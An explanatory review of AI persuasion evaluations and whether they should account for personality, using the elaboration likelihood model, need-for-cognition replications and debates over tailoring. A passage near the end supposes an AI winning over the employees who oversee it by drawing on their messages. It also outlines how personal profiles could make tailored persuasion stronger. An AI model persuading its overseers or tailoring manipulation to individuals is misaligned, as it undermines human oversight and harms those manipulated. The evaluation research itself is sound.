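# Should measurements of AI persuasion account for differences in personality?

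## What a persuasion evaluation measures, and what the elaboration likelihood model predicts

A persuasion evaluation is an experiment in which people talk to an AI system, or read messages it has written, and researchers compare their views or actions afterwards with those of a control group. AI companies and government institutes run these experiments to learn how strongly large language models can influence people. They worry about fraud, disinformation, covert political campaigns, and AI systems that might win over the people who oversee them. The result is usually a single figure for how far the average participant's view moved.

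Psychologists have argued for decades that the same message affects people differently. The elaboration likelihood model (ELM), a theory of persuasion that Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed from the late 1970s, links these differences to how much a person thinks about the arguments. Personality research offers other possible explanations, chiefly the five broad traits known as the Big Five. If the differences are large, the average effect measured in an evaluation depends on who took part, and it may be a poor guide to the effect on the people whose views change most. Whether evaluations should measure personality depends on what they average over and what the psychology predicts.

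### The standard design

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that is common in the field, with variations. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether AI could out-persuade skilled humans, including champion debaters. They recruited adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid them about £12 an hour. Each participant first rated one of ten positions on UK policy by answering three questions on a 0–100 scale, and the researchers averaged the answers. They then randomly assigned each participant to talk with a persuasive AI, a human persuader, or, as a control, an AI that chatted about something neutral. The conversations lasted two to ten exchanges, typically about 15 minutes in the persuasive conditions. Afterwards, participants answered the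 same three questions.

The average effect compares people who talked to the persuasive AI with a control group who had a harmless chat. It is the mean second rating in the AI group minus the mean second rating in the control group, adjusted for where each person started. For the AI in the team's first two studies, it was 13.9 points.

The control group matters because people's answers can change for reasons other than persuasion. Someone may have answered carelessly the first time, or may feel differently on reflection. Random assignment balances these influences, and every personality trait, across the groups, apart from chance differences. Personality therefore cannot bias the estimate for the people in the study, but the estimate may not hold for other people.

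Persuasion studies use different control conditions, which changes what their measured effects mean. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), which tested each of six models on twelve topics, about a quarter of participants were in a control group that talked to a chatbot about travel. Half of the topics concerned how chatbots and humans should interact, so just using a chatbot might have shifted people's views on them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Google DeepMind's published results for Gemini 3 Pro. Its control group read information cards that favored one side, as the AI did. The measured effect is therefore what a conversation adds beyond one-sided reading. A ten-point effect would be more impressive in this design than in one that used a chat about travel as the control.

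Evaluations also differ in the outcome they measure. Akbulut and colleagues followed the final rating with tasks in which participants could commit to an action or put money behind their view. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covers both attitudes and behaviour, such as giving away a bonus payment. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, that work showed that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, so a change in people's ratings may not mean a change in what they will do.

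A score also reflects elicitation, meaning the prompting, training and information that researchers give a model to bring out its best performance. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of experiment on a much larger scale and compared prompts. Telling a model only to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to load the conversation with facts and evidence produced 10.6. They also compared models by average effect. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 11.8 points, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 scored 9.1. These gaps are small enough that a different set of participants might have produced a different order.

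### Averages and subgroups

Researchers can't observe an AI's effect on one particular person, because they can't put the same person through both the treatment and control conditions from the same starting point. A participant who moves 20 points after the conversation might have moved 5 points anyway. Researchers therefore can't identify the most susceptible people by picking the participants whose ratings changed most, since some of those participants were persuaded but others gave a noisy first answer.

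What researchers can estimate is a subgroup effect: the average effect among people who share some characteristic that the researchers measured before the conversation. They compare the members of the subgroup who got the AI with the members who got the control. The overall average is then the sum of each group's share of the sample times its effect:

$$\text{average effect} = \sum_g w_g \, \tau_g$$

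Here $w_g$ is the fraction of participants in group $g$ and $\tau_g$ is the effect in that group. A characteristic is a moderator if $\tau_g$ differs between the groups it defines. The average effect depends on the mix of participants only if the group effects differ. In that case, two laboratories can test the same AI correctly and get different averages because they recruited different people.

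Some characteristics do moderate the effect. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the AI's position. This may be partly because a person at 20 on the scale has more room to move up than a person at 80. Akbulut and colleagues found that results differed between participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and they warn against applying results from one region to another. Neither starting opinion nor country is a personality trait, but these findings show that the weights in the formula can matter in practice. Several teams now routinely examine subgroups. *DeliberationBench* includes a research question on them, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics, some of them psychological, changed the AI's lead over human persuaders.

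### How the elaboration likelihood model works

By the late 1970s, research on persuasion had produced many results that seemed to contradict one another. Expert speakers were more persuasive than non-experts in some experiments, equally persuasive in others, and less persuasive in the rest. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) proposed that these findings are consistent once we account for how much the audience was thinking.

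In the elaboration likelihood model, people are assumed to want correct attitudes but to be unable or unwilling to put the same effort into every question. Elaboration is how carefully a person examines the arguments in a message and compares them with what they already know. Careful elaboration requires both motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the issue affects them personally, when they feel responsible for the outcome, or when they generally enjoy thinking. Their ability depends on factors such as prior knowledge, distraction and how comprehensible the message is. A voter who cares a great deal about a tax reform but cannot follow the economics will rely on shortcuts, as will an economist who could follow it but isn't motivated to pay attention.

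When elaboration is high, argument quality decides the outcome. In the ELM's sense, an argument is strong if it prompts mostly favourable thoughts in people who think about it, and weak if it prompts mostly unfavourable ones. Because this definition depends on the audience's reaction, a false claim can be a strong argument as long as the audience does not notice that it is false. This matters for AI because Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal amounts of persuasion, and that participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

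As elaboration falls, cues become more important relative to arguments. A cue is a feature that can persuade without any scrutiny of the arguments, such as the speaker's expertise or the message's length or fluency. Petty and Cacioppo call persuasion through careful thought the central route and persuasion through cues the peripheral route. In their theory, the two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most real cases lie between them.

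In the elaboration likelihood model, a single variable can serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how much a person thinks and in which direction. For example, a careful reader may weigh each claim in a message, so that every good one adds a little, while an inattentive reader may notice only that there are many claims and conclude that the case must be sound. The AI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against about 12 when held to human length and speed, and the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. The researchers list possible explanations, including that each claim adds something, that more claims give each person a better chance of meeting an argument that suits them, and that quantity works as a cue. They cannot determine from their data which of these explanations hold.

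Elaboration can also be biased. A couple comparing mortgages will probably judge the arguments on their merits, since they don't care which bank has the better offer. Parents deciding whether their child is a delinquent may think just as hard, but to reach the answer they want. High elaboration therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy or openness to persuasion.

According to the last of the ELM's seven postulates, attitudes that people form through more thought should last longer, resist counter-arguments better and predict behaviour better than attitudes they pick up from cues. The theory's explanation is that someone who has worked through an issue has connected the new view to more of what they know and has brought it to mind more often. A rating taken minutes after a conversation counts both kinds of change equally. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten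 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI still kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did. The researchers had some reason to expect its influence to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate each claim. Fading alone does not show which route people took, because thoughtful changes also fade, only more slowly.

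### Need for cognition and the Big Five

Need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, is the personality trait most closely linked to the ELM. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire that asks people how well statements such as "I prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. The usual version has 18 items, and a shorter one has six. The ELM treats need for cognition as part of a person's motivation to think about a message. People who score high tend to do so even when nothing obliges them to.

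The ELM therefore predicts an interaction between need for cognition and argument quality. Strong arguments should persuade high scorers more than low scorers, and weak arguments should persuade high scorers less, because high scorers notice how good or flawed the arguments are. A textbook figure in Macmillan's *Need for Cognition* shows this pattern in data from 1983, where argument strength made less difference to students with low scores.

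One can write the prediction as an equation. Let $N$ be a person's need for cognition and $Q$ the quality of the arguments, each measured from its average:

$$\text{attitude change} = a + bN + cQ + dNQ$$

The ELM predicts that $d$ is positive. It makes no general prediction about $b$, which describes whether high scorers move more or less than low scorers when the arguments are of average quality. So the theory does not imply that people low in need for cognition are gullible. They rely more on cues, but a cue can make a message less persuasive as well as more. Briñol and Petty's *Individual Differences in Attitude Change* also reviews experiments in which low scorers did examine the arguments, for instance when the topic affected them personally or the source looked untrustworthy.

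Suppose a team tests one AI and correlates each participant's need for cognition with the size of the persuasive effect. If the AI's arguments are mostly strong, the equation suggests a positive correlation. If they are mostly weak, the correlation may be negative, and with a mixture it could be close to zero. All three results are compatible with the ELM. A correlation near zero might mean that the trait is irrelevant, or that the effects of strong and weak arguments cancelled out. To test the interaction between need for cognition and argument quality, researchers have to vary argument quality, or at least measure it.

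The Big Five are broader. Personality psychologists arrived at them by looking for statistical clusters among the many words and questions that people use to describe one another:

- openness, an interest in new ideas and experiences
- conscientiousness, or being organised and dependable
- extraversion, which covers sociability and assertiveness
- agreeableness, a tendency to be warm and cooperative
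- neuroticism, a proneness to worry and distress (its opposite is emotional stability)

Need for cognition correlates with openness but is distinct from it. The ELM assigns no specific role to the Big Five traits. A trait such as extraversion could in principle play any of the roles the theory allows, so the ELM alone does not predict whether extraverts should be easier or harder to persuade. Most of the studies of these traits that Briñol and Petty describe found instead that messages worked better when their style resembled the recipient's personality.

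### Three things that go by the name of individual differences

Discussions of personality and AI persuasion often run together three claims that have quite different consequences for a score.

**General persuadability.** Some people may move more towards any view they hear, regardless of who argues for it or how. Briñol and Petty describe a questionnaire on resistance to persuasion, with items such as "It is hard for me to change my ideas", and older research in which more intelligent people tended to change their minds less. If a panel contains unusually persuadable people, every model's score goes up. For example, if the panel is a fifth more persuadable than the public, a model that would move the public 10 points scores 12, and a model that would move it 5 points scores 6. This doesn't change how the models rank, but it biases absolute claims, such as whether a model has crossed a fixed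 threshold, and comparisons between studies that recruited differently.

In a fit effect, a personality trait changes which appeals persuade someone without making them more persuadable overall. Petty and Cacioppo cite a study by Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono that used advertisements for products such as a flavoured coffee. One version promised a cosy evening and the other described the taste. High self-monitors, who care a lot about the image they project, offered to pay more for products with the image advertisement, while low self-monitors offered more after the factual one. Petty and Cacioppo think both groups were weighing the product's merits but disagreed about what those merits were, so a fit effect need not involve shallow thinking.

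If an AI argues in one fixed style, its score depends on how many participants that style suits. An AI that can infer participants' personalities might do better with all of them by tailoring its messages to each one. If so, an evaluation that gives the AI no information about personality, and little chance to infer it, would understate how persuasive the same AI could be with a user's profile. However, *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) reports that matching a message to a person usually helps but sometimes backfires.

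The most troublesome possibility for anyone who ranks models is that a trait changes which of two models persuades better, so that one is more persuasive for some people and less persuasive for others. Under the ELM, this could happen if one model offers solid evidence in plain prose, while another writes fluently and confidently but has thin arguments. People who enjoy thinking should respond better to the evidence, and people who skim might respond better to the fluent, confident writing. This is hypothetical until someone finds two real models that differ in this way, but working through the arithmetic shows when the make-up of a sample can produce a misleading ranking.

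### An invented example with two models

In this invented example, Model A moves people high in need for cognition by 14 points and people low in it by 8. Model B moves the two groups by 6 and 12 points, respectively. Two teams test both models, one on a sample with 70% high scorers and the other on a sample with 30%.

| | Effect on high scorers | Effect on low scorers | Average, 70% high scorers | Average, 30% high scorers |
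|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14 | 8 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| Model B | 6 | 12 | 7.8 | 10.2 |

For model A in the 70% sample the sum is 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 8 = 12.2, and the other averages follow in the same way. One team reports that A is far ahead, by 4.4 points. The other reports that B is slightly ahead, by 0.4. Neither has made a mistake. If $p$ is the share of high scorers, A's lead is

$$8p - 4(1 - p) = 12p - 4$$

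which is zero when $p$ is one third. The order flips only if the sample and the population of interest lie on opposite sides of that line. A sample with 70% high scorers would still rank the models correctly for a population with 50%, although it would exaggerate the gap, giving 4.4 points where the truth is 2.

If model B instead moved low scorers by 7 points, and nothing else changed, A would lead by 8 points among high scorers and by 1 among low scorers. Its overall lead would be 5.9 points in the first sample and 3.1 in the second. No mix of the two groups could reverse the order, because a weighted average of the two leads can't fall below the smaller one, which is 1 point. Need for cognition would still substantially moderate model A's effect, with a 6-point difference between the groups, but a team that had never measured it would still have picked the right model.

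## Three views on whether personality belongs in the measurement

In the example of the two models, the make-up of the sample mattered because model A was ahead in one group and behind in the other. Researchers disagree about how often such reversals happen and whether other problems should be addressed first. Hardly any have written about whether an AI evaluation should include a personality questionnaire, so each view below combines what its holders have said with an inference from how they do their research.

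### Report the average, then check subgroups

The best argument for trusting an average comes from political science. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) argues that when people meet facts and arguments for a position, nearly all of them move slightly towards it, by similar amounts. Someone who opposes immigration and reads an argument for it will probably still oppose it afterwards, but slightly less, and a supporter will become slightly more supportive. On a graph, the two groups' opinions form lines that are far apart but roughly parallel. The book rejects the idea that people twist unwelcome evidence to confirm what they already believed, so that arguing with them makes them more extreme.

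In its strong form, the thesis is that a message has exactly the same effect on everyone. Coppock thinks this is plainly false, since a large enough experiment could show that a message moves Democrats by 3 points and Republicans by 5, but he argues that such gaps rarely matter in politics. In its weak form, the thesis is that no group moves in the opposite direction to the message. He allows that a group has probably done so somewhere, but he denies that it is normal.

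He also warns that the size of a difference depends on how one measures it. Between 2001 and 2019, support for same-sex marriage in American polls rose by 28 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. But relative to its starting level, support grew more among Republicans, by 76% compared with 65% among Democrats. Personality researchers face the same problem. If agreeable people start closer to the AI's position, they have less room to move on a 0–100 scale, and agreeableness will look like a moderator even if it has no effect on persuasion.

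The thesis covers arguments but not what Coppock calls group cues, messages about who supports what. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. The groups he discusses differ by party, age, race, education and gender, so applying the thesis to traits such as need for cognition or extraversion is an extrapolation. Jamie Druckman, a political scientist, raises this gap in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, 2023), a discussion of the book. Druckman objects that the book does not explore how responses differ with people's ability and motivation to think, as theories like the ELM predict they do.

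Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They note that tailoring political messages depends on different groups responding differently to different messages. They cite research suggesting that this is rare, but also studies in which tailoring helped.

The team from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute has not published an argument against measuring personality, so its position has to be inferred from its practice. Some of the characteristics it checks are psychological. In the comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues first estimated the average effect. They then looked for exceptions across 14 characteristics they had listed in advance, which split the participants into 49 overlapping groups, and adjusted the tests of those characteristics for the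 number of tests. Without this adjustment, a team using the usual 5% threshold would have about an even chance of finding at least one "significant" moderator among 14 characteristics that made no difference, if the tests were independent.

If persuasion were roughly parallel across groups, many comparisons between models would be safe. Suppose that for any single model, the effects on any two groups differ by at most $\delta$ points. One model's lead over another can then differ between groups by at most $2\delta$. If model A leads by more than $2\delta$ in one sample, it leads in every group and in any other mix of those groups. For example, if a model's effects range from 3 to 5 points, $\delta$ is 2 and any lead above 4 points is safe. The three models whose scores Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 were all within 3 points of one another, so rough parallelism of this size would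 not guarantee their order. The order might still be the same in every group, because the leads don't change if the groups differ by the same amount for every model.

### Measure traits first, and let the AI use them

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study persuasion at business schools, think researchers should ask when AI tailoring works, not whether it does. They made this argument in a letter responding to Hackenburg and Margetts, who had found no overall advantage from giving GPT-4 facts such as the recipient's age and party. According to *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), the letter offered two explanations that would make this result unsurprising: the AI had not tailored its messages enough, and it had worked from simple demographic facts when it needed rich psychological ones.

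Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) gives Teeny's example of why broad categories fail. An advertiser might show a science-fiction fan a commercial for a fantasy film because the genres seem close, even though that fan can't stand dragons and elves. Knowing what a person values should help more than knowing their category.

Teeny and Matz (2026), in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, say that tailoring a message requires finding out what matters to a person and then writing something that fits. Both steps used to be slow and expensive, but generative AI makes them cheap. They sort studies by where the personal information came from, what kind it was, how the researchers used it and how they delivered the message. A null result for one combination, such as a single static message based on age and party, is weak evidence about the effect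 of a long conversation with an AI that has the person's personality profile.

Tailoring can help even if Coppock is right that nobody moves the wrong way. Suppose an appeal to excitement moves half of an audience 5 points and an appeal to security moves them 3, while the other half responds in reverse. Either appeal averages 4 points when everyone receives it, but an AI that gives each person the better one averages 5, a quarter more. If the two figures were 9 and 3, matching would raise the average from 6 to 9. If an appeal instead moved half the audience 6 points forward and the other half 6 points back, the average would be zero. A team that looked only at that average would conclude that the appeal did nothing, although a persuader who knew whom to send it to could use it well.

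If Teeny and Matz are right, a test that withholds psychological information might understate a model's abilities. Safety evaluations meant to measure what a model can do at its best should then include personality questionnaires, though Teeny and Matz do not say this themselves.

Hackenburg and Margetts accept much of the criticism. They agree that GPT-4 tailored its messages only slightly, and they had already described their result as a possible lower bound. But they find it puzzling that anyone would expect demographic facts to be useless, given how strongly party, race, age and gender shape political attitudes. Campaigns also have those facts, and seldom have psychological profiles. The lack of profiles is less of a limit for a company that runs a chatbot than for a campaign that sends out messages. Teeny notes in Kellogg Insight that people confide in chatbots, which could prompt them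 to reveal more. He also thinks too much tailoring could backfire if people find it creepy.

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), the team behind the Talk2AI project, come closer to a recommendation about measurement. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, they object that most studies reduce persuasion to a single end-point. Drawing on the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), they reason that a chatbot can persuade in two ways: it gives reasons to people who want to examine them, and it can sway people who don't with a fluent, confident, sociable manner. By this reasoning, need for cognition should affect which of these matters, and trust in AI should affect how closely people check what they read. A test that ignores the chatbot's manner might wrongly attribute its effect to the arguments.

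They therefore call for "psychologically interpretable measures" of AI influence, partly to inform regulation. The phrase covers more than personality, and their main examples are emotional language and fallacies in the conversation itself. Their own study measures traits with short questionnaires on trust in AI, need for cognition and the Big Five before each conversation. The timing matters because a conversation can change how people describe themselves. One experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured susceptibility to persuasion in the exit survey. Someone who has just noticed that an AI misled them may answer such questions differently than they would have before the conversation.

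### Study the setting and who takes part

In most experiments, participants have agreed to talk and are paid for it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this enforced exposure and object that it leaves out whether people regard political outreach by AI as legitimate. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* adds that a political persuader has to attract people's attention as well as convince them. John Sides, another of the political scientists in *Conversation Among Critics*, similarly doubts that parallel persuasion in survey experiments tells us much about public opinion, because different people encounter different messages outside the experiments.

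Whether people talk to a chatbot at all could matter more than their personality. Suppose a campaign chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 10 points, and one in twenty of those it approaches will talk. The average effect across everyone it approaches is half a point. If the campaign found people who were just as willing to talk but had a trait that raised the effect to 12 points, the average would be 0.6 points. If it instead doubled the share who talk, the average would be 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues make a version of this argument. They note that exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, and that people who would not opt into their study might respond differently.

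The calculation treats participation and personality as separate, but they may be related. If agreeable people are more willing to talk to a political chatbot, personality affects the result before the conversation starts, so a researcher who cares about participation has a reason to measure personality.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind want evaluators to test models in the high-stakes areas where people are likely to use them. They argue that manipulation happens between an AI and a person, so a test on simulated users can't establish whether it succeeds. Their own study covered public policy, finance and health in three countries. The ELM gives some support to testing in context, since someone low in need for cognition may examine advice about their own savings more closely than someone high in it examines a policy that doesn't affect them.

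Linch (2026) goes further in discounting laboratory results in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including deception, relationship-building, capturing attention and influencing people en masse. Experiments suggest that AI matches or beats professionals at narrow tasks, but its reach and visible impact look much smaller than those results would imply. Linch gives more weight to this apparent lack of impact and guesses, with moderate uncertainty, that AI's persuasive ability is somewhere between that of the median human and the median professional.

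That judgement is hard to check, because a small visible impact might mean that AI persuades poorly outside the laboratory, that few people have used it for this purpose, or that nobody has noticed the influence. Linch also thinks experiments may understate what models can do, partly because ethical rules limit what researchers can let them try. So the review gives a good reason to want more realistic tests, but it doesn't include a method for adjusting a laboratory score.

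Nobody in this group directly compares how much setting and personality matter. The claim that setting should come first is an inference from where they put their effort.

### Where the views agree and where they part

These researchers all agree that people respond differently and that studies should still report averages. A team could combine their approaches by testing an AI in several settings, reporting the average for each and giving every participant a short questionnaire. But the approaches draw on the same limited money, participants' time and statistical precision. The choice between them depends on five disagreements, most of which evidence could settle.

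One question is whether trait effects are stable. If agreeable people are persuaded more than others in one study and less in the next, an evaluator can't use agreeableness to correct a score. Someone who favours measuring traits can answer that the elaboration likelihood model predicts such reversals when argument quality changes. That defends the theory, but an evaluator would still need to know how good a new model's arguments are before using the trait to correct its score.

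Researchers also disagree about whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. They can test this by giving the same model a correct profile of the person, no profile or a false one. Comparing the correct profile with no profile shows whether tailoring beats the model's best general message. Comparing it with the false profile shows whether any benefit comes from matching the message to the person, or just from a message that seems personal.

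The disagreement that matters most for rankings is whether traits alter comparisons between models. One can write the effect of model $m$ on group $g$ as a sum:

$$\tau_{mg} = \mu_m + \pi_g + \varphi_{mg}$$

Here $\mu_m$ is how persuasive the model is overall, $\pi_g$ is how persuadable the group is by any model, and $\varphi_{mg}$ is the part of the model's effect on that group that the other two terms don't explain. Only $\varphi_{mg}$ can make the models rank differently in different groups. A study that tests only one model can't separate $\varphi_{mg}$ from $\pi_g$, so a trait effect found in such a study doesn't show that a ranking is unreliable.

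Researchers also disagree about how far panel results apply to people outside the panel. If a panel has too few people low in openness, researchers who measured openness can give those participants more weight. This works only if those participants respond as similar people outside the panel would. Someone who would never join a paid study may respond differently from a participant with the same personality scores, and reweighting cannot correct for that difference.

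Finally, people use these measurements to make different decisions. A company checking whether its new model is more persuasive than its last one needs a fair comparison, and an average may be enough. An election regulator needs to know how many voters will talk to the chatbot at all. A laboratory may worry that an AI could win over the few employees who oversee it. Those employees are not a random sample of the public, and the AI may have read years of their messages, so the average effect on strangers could be a poor guide. The case for testing with personal information is strongest in this situation.

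## Do need for cognition and the Big Five predict who is persuaded?

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists used human-written messages to test how stable the effects of personality traits on persuasion are. Need for cognition has a more consistent effect than the Big Five. It changes how much argument quality matters, though far less than the original experiment suggested. Results for the Big Five differ between studies, sometimes even in direction.

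### Personal relevance and the compulsory exam

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the theory's central prediction on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. The students thought they were rating the recording's broadcast quality.

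The researchers varied three things. Half of the students heard that the university might introduce the exam the following year, so that they would have to take it, and the other half heard that it was ten years away. Half heard strong arguments, such as that these exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The other half heard weak ones, such as that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Half believed that the recording drew on a report from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor, while the rest believed that a high-school class had prepared it. This made eight groups of about 18 students.

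The table gives each group's average attitude on a standardised scale, where higher numbers mean more support for the exam. A control group that heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| Exam next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Exam next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Exam in ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

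When the exam was a year away, strong arguments made people about 1.1 units more favourable than weak ones did, averaged over the two sources. When it was ten years away, the gap was 0.3. The expert's advantage over the other source grew from 0.1 units for the nearby exam to 0.7 for the distant one. The elaboration likelihood model (ELM) predicts this pattern, although the result for expertise only just reached statistical significance. Only two groups were significantly more favourable than the control group, and both had heard strong arguments about an exam they might have to take.

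Two further results make it harder to separate arguments from cues. The students used an 11-point scale to rate how qualified the author was. Attributing the report to the commission raised this rating by 1.1 points, but strong arguments raised it by 2.7. People evidently infer expertise from what someone says, so a chatbot with no credentials may still come across as an expert. The students also remembered more of the strong arguments than the weak ones, but the number they remembered had almost no correlation with how much they agreed. Testing what participants remember from a conversation would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring their views.

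Every version of the recording contained eight arguments, so that people could not use the number of arguments as a cue. An earlier experiment by Shelly Chaiken had varied the number, which left unclear whether people had weighed the arguments or just counted them.

In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern with magazine advertisements. Argument quality had more effect on students who had a reason to care about the product. Whether a sports celebrity or an ordinary citizen endorsed the product had more effect on the other students. Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis also supported the argument-quality prediction overall.

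However, "having a reason to care" covers several things. In a meta-analysis of research on involvement, Johnson and Eagly argue that three research traditions had been using the word "involvement" differently. A student who may have to sit an exam wants to know whether the exam is a good idea. Someone whose position on abortion is part of their identity may care just as much, but mainly about defending that position. An evaluator who asks participants how important an issue is to them would give both people the same score, though they may respond to a good argument in opposite ways.

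### Need for cognition after replication

The 1981 experiment gave people a reason to think, while Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) looked at people who think hard without being given one. They gave just over 100 students, drawn from the top and bottom thirds of the need for cognition scale, strong or weak arguments for the same kind of exam. Both groups rated the strong arguments as better, but the difference was larger among high scorers. This interaction explained 17% of the variation in ratings that the rest of the analysis left unexplained (95% confidence interval 6% to 29%).

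Many Labs 3, a project in which researchers at about twenty sites repeated ten psychology studies, tested the prediction on a much larger sample of 2,365 people. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Strong arguments again did better than weak ones, but the difference explained only about 3% of the variation, compared with 59% in the original study. Need for cognition had no detectable effect on the size of this difference.

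Differences in method could explain some of this gap. Many Labs 3 used a six-item questionnaire that measured the trait less reliably than the original 34 items, which alone would reduce the explained variation by about a quarter. The original study also left out the middle third of scorers, which raises the explained variation by up to about half if scores follow a bell curve. Together, these differences might reduce an effect of 17% to about 10%. But the upper end of the confidence interval in Many Labs 3 was 0.2%, and the researchers still found no interaction when they analysed only the top and bottom thirds.

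A more promising explanation is that the strong and weak arguments were too alike. If readers can barely tell them apart, the difference should affect people who enjoy thinking little more than it affects anyone else. Yet the sites where strong arguments had the biggest advantage tended, if anything, to have weaker interactions between need for cognition and argument strength, which is some evidence against this explanation.

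Petty and Cacioppo responded by listing possible problems with the replication, and Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of them. They reported that a revised procedure produced the interaction when the Many Labs 3 procedure did not. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) repeated that work at nine sites with 1,219 participants. The revised procedure produced the interaction again, but the interaction explained only about 2.4% of the remaining variation, roughly a seventh of the original figure. The paper could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one, but still recommends using it with large samples.

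The interaction is therefore probably real and small. How small is easier to judge in points. Suppose that people's ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 20 points once the other factors are accounted for. In the equation for need for cognition and argument quality, let $Q$ be +1 for the strong message and −1 for the weak one, and measure $N$ in standard deviations. The interaction coefficient is then

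$$d = 20 \times \sqrt{0.025} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

where 0.025 is the effect size that Ebersole and colleagues reported, the ratio of explained to unexplained variation. Someone one standard deviation above the average in need for cognition would end up 3.2 points more favourable than the average person after the strong message, and 3.2 points less favourable after the weak one. The confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 4.7 points. Some evaluations separate AI models by less than this, so the effect could matter if models differed as much in argument quality as these messages did.

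Need for cognition may matter more some time after a message than immediately after it. Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) found that high and low scorers could change their attitudes by similar amounts at first, but the high scorers' new attitudes lasted longer and held up better against an opposing message. Research on the sleeper effect, in which a message from an untrustworthy source becomes more persuasive over time, suggests something similar. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and found that the delayed increase was larger when people had more ability or motivation to think about the message, and when they learned about the source only after the message. An evaluation that measures attitudes only once, minutes after a conversation, could miss a difference between high and low scorers that appears within weeks.

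The other half of the prediction, that people who think less rely more on cues, has weaker support in research on individual differences. Repetition can persuade without scrutiny, as people are more inclined to believe a statement they have seen before. De keersmaecker, Rand and colleagues (2019) found this effect in all seven of their studies, which had 2,196 participants and used trivia and partisan headlines. They found no evidence that it depended on cognitive ability or on whether people preferred intuition to analysis. However, these measures differ from need for cognition, and judging whether a statement is true differs from changing one's opinion on a policy.

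*Cognition, affect, and intuition as predictors of susceptibility to persuasion* (Abuelezz, Barhamgi and colleagues, 2026) found that the link between personality traits and persuasion depended on the tactic. The researchers asked 651 people in Britain and the Arab Gulf states to imagine that a member of their online group wanted them to try a new app. Each participant judged scenarios with and without six classic persuasion tactics, such as mentioning that hundreds of others had installed the app. The researchers tested whether need for cognition, faith in intuition and need for affect (how far people seek out emotional experiences) predicted the change in willingness to risk trying the app. Need for affect was strongly associated with taking the risk when the person asking was likeable, but only in the British sample. Together, the three traits best predicted the change when the request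 relied on returning a favour. A single score for susceptibility to cues would have hidden these differences.

### Objections to the theory

The ELM's definition of argument quality can be criticised as circular. Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments from a set that had drawn mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier test, and their weak ones from a set that had drawn mostly objections. If strong arguments are defined as those that win over people who think about them, their strength can't explain why they win those people over.

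This is a fair criticism of the ELM, which doesn't explain what makes arguments good. It applies less to the experiments, because the earlier test did not guarantee that strong arguments would work better for an exam next year than for one in ten years, and in Many Labs 3 the predicted interaction did not appear. But the definition means that evaluators can't establish the quality of an AI's arguments just by reading them. They would have to show the arguments to a separate group of people, record their thoughts, and repeat this for each new model.

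Critics also object that the theory is too flexible. It allows one variable to play several roles. Petty and colleagues give the example of rhetorical questions, which made people think more about an issue that did not affect them but disrupted their thinking about one that did. Briñol and Petty make a similar assumption about personality, namely that the same motive can lead to different outcomes in different situations and people. A psychologist can therefore explain nearly any correlation between a trait and persuasion after finding it.

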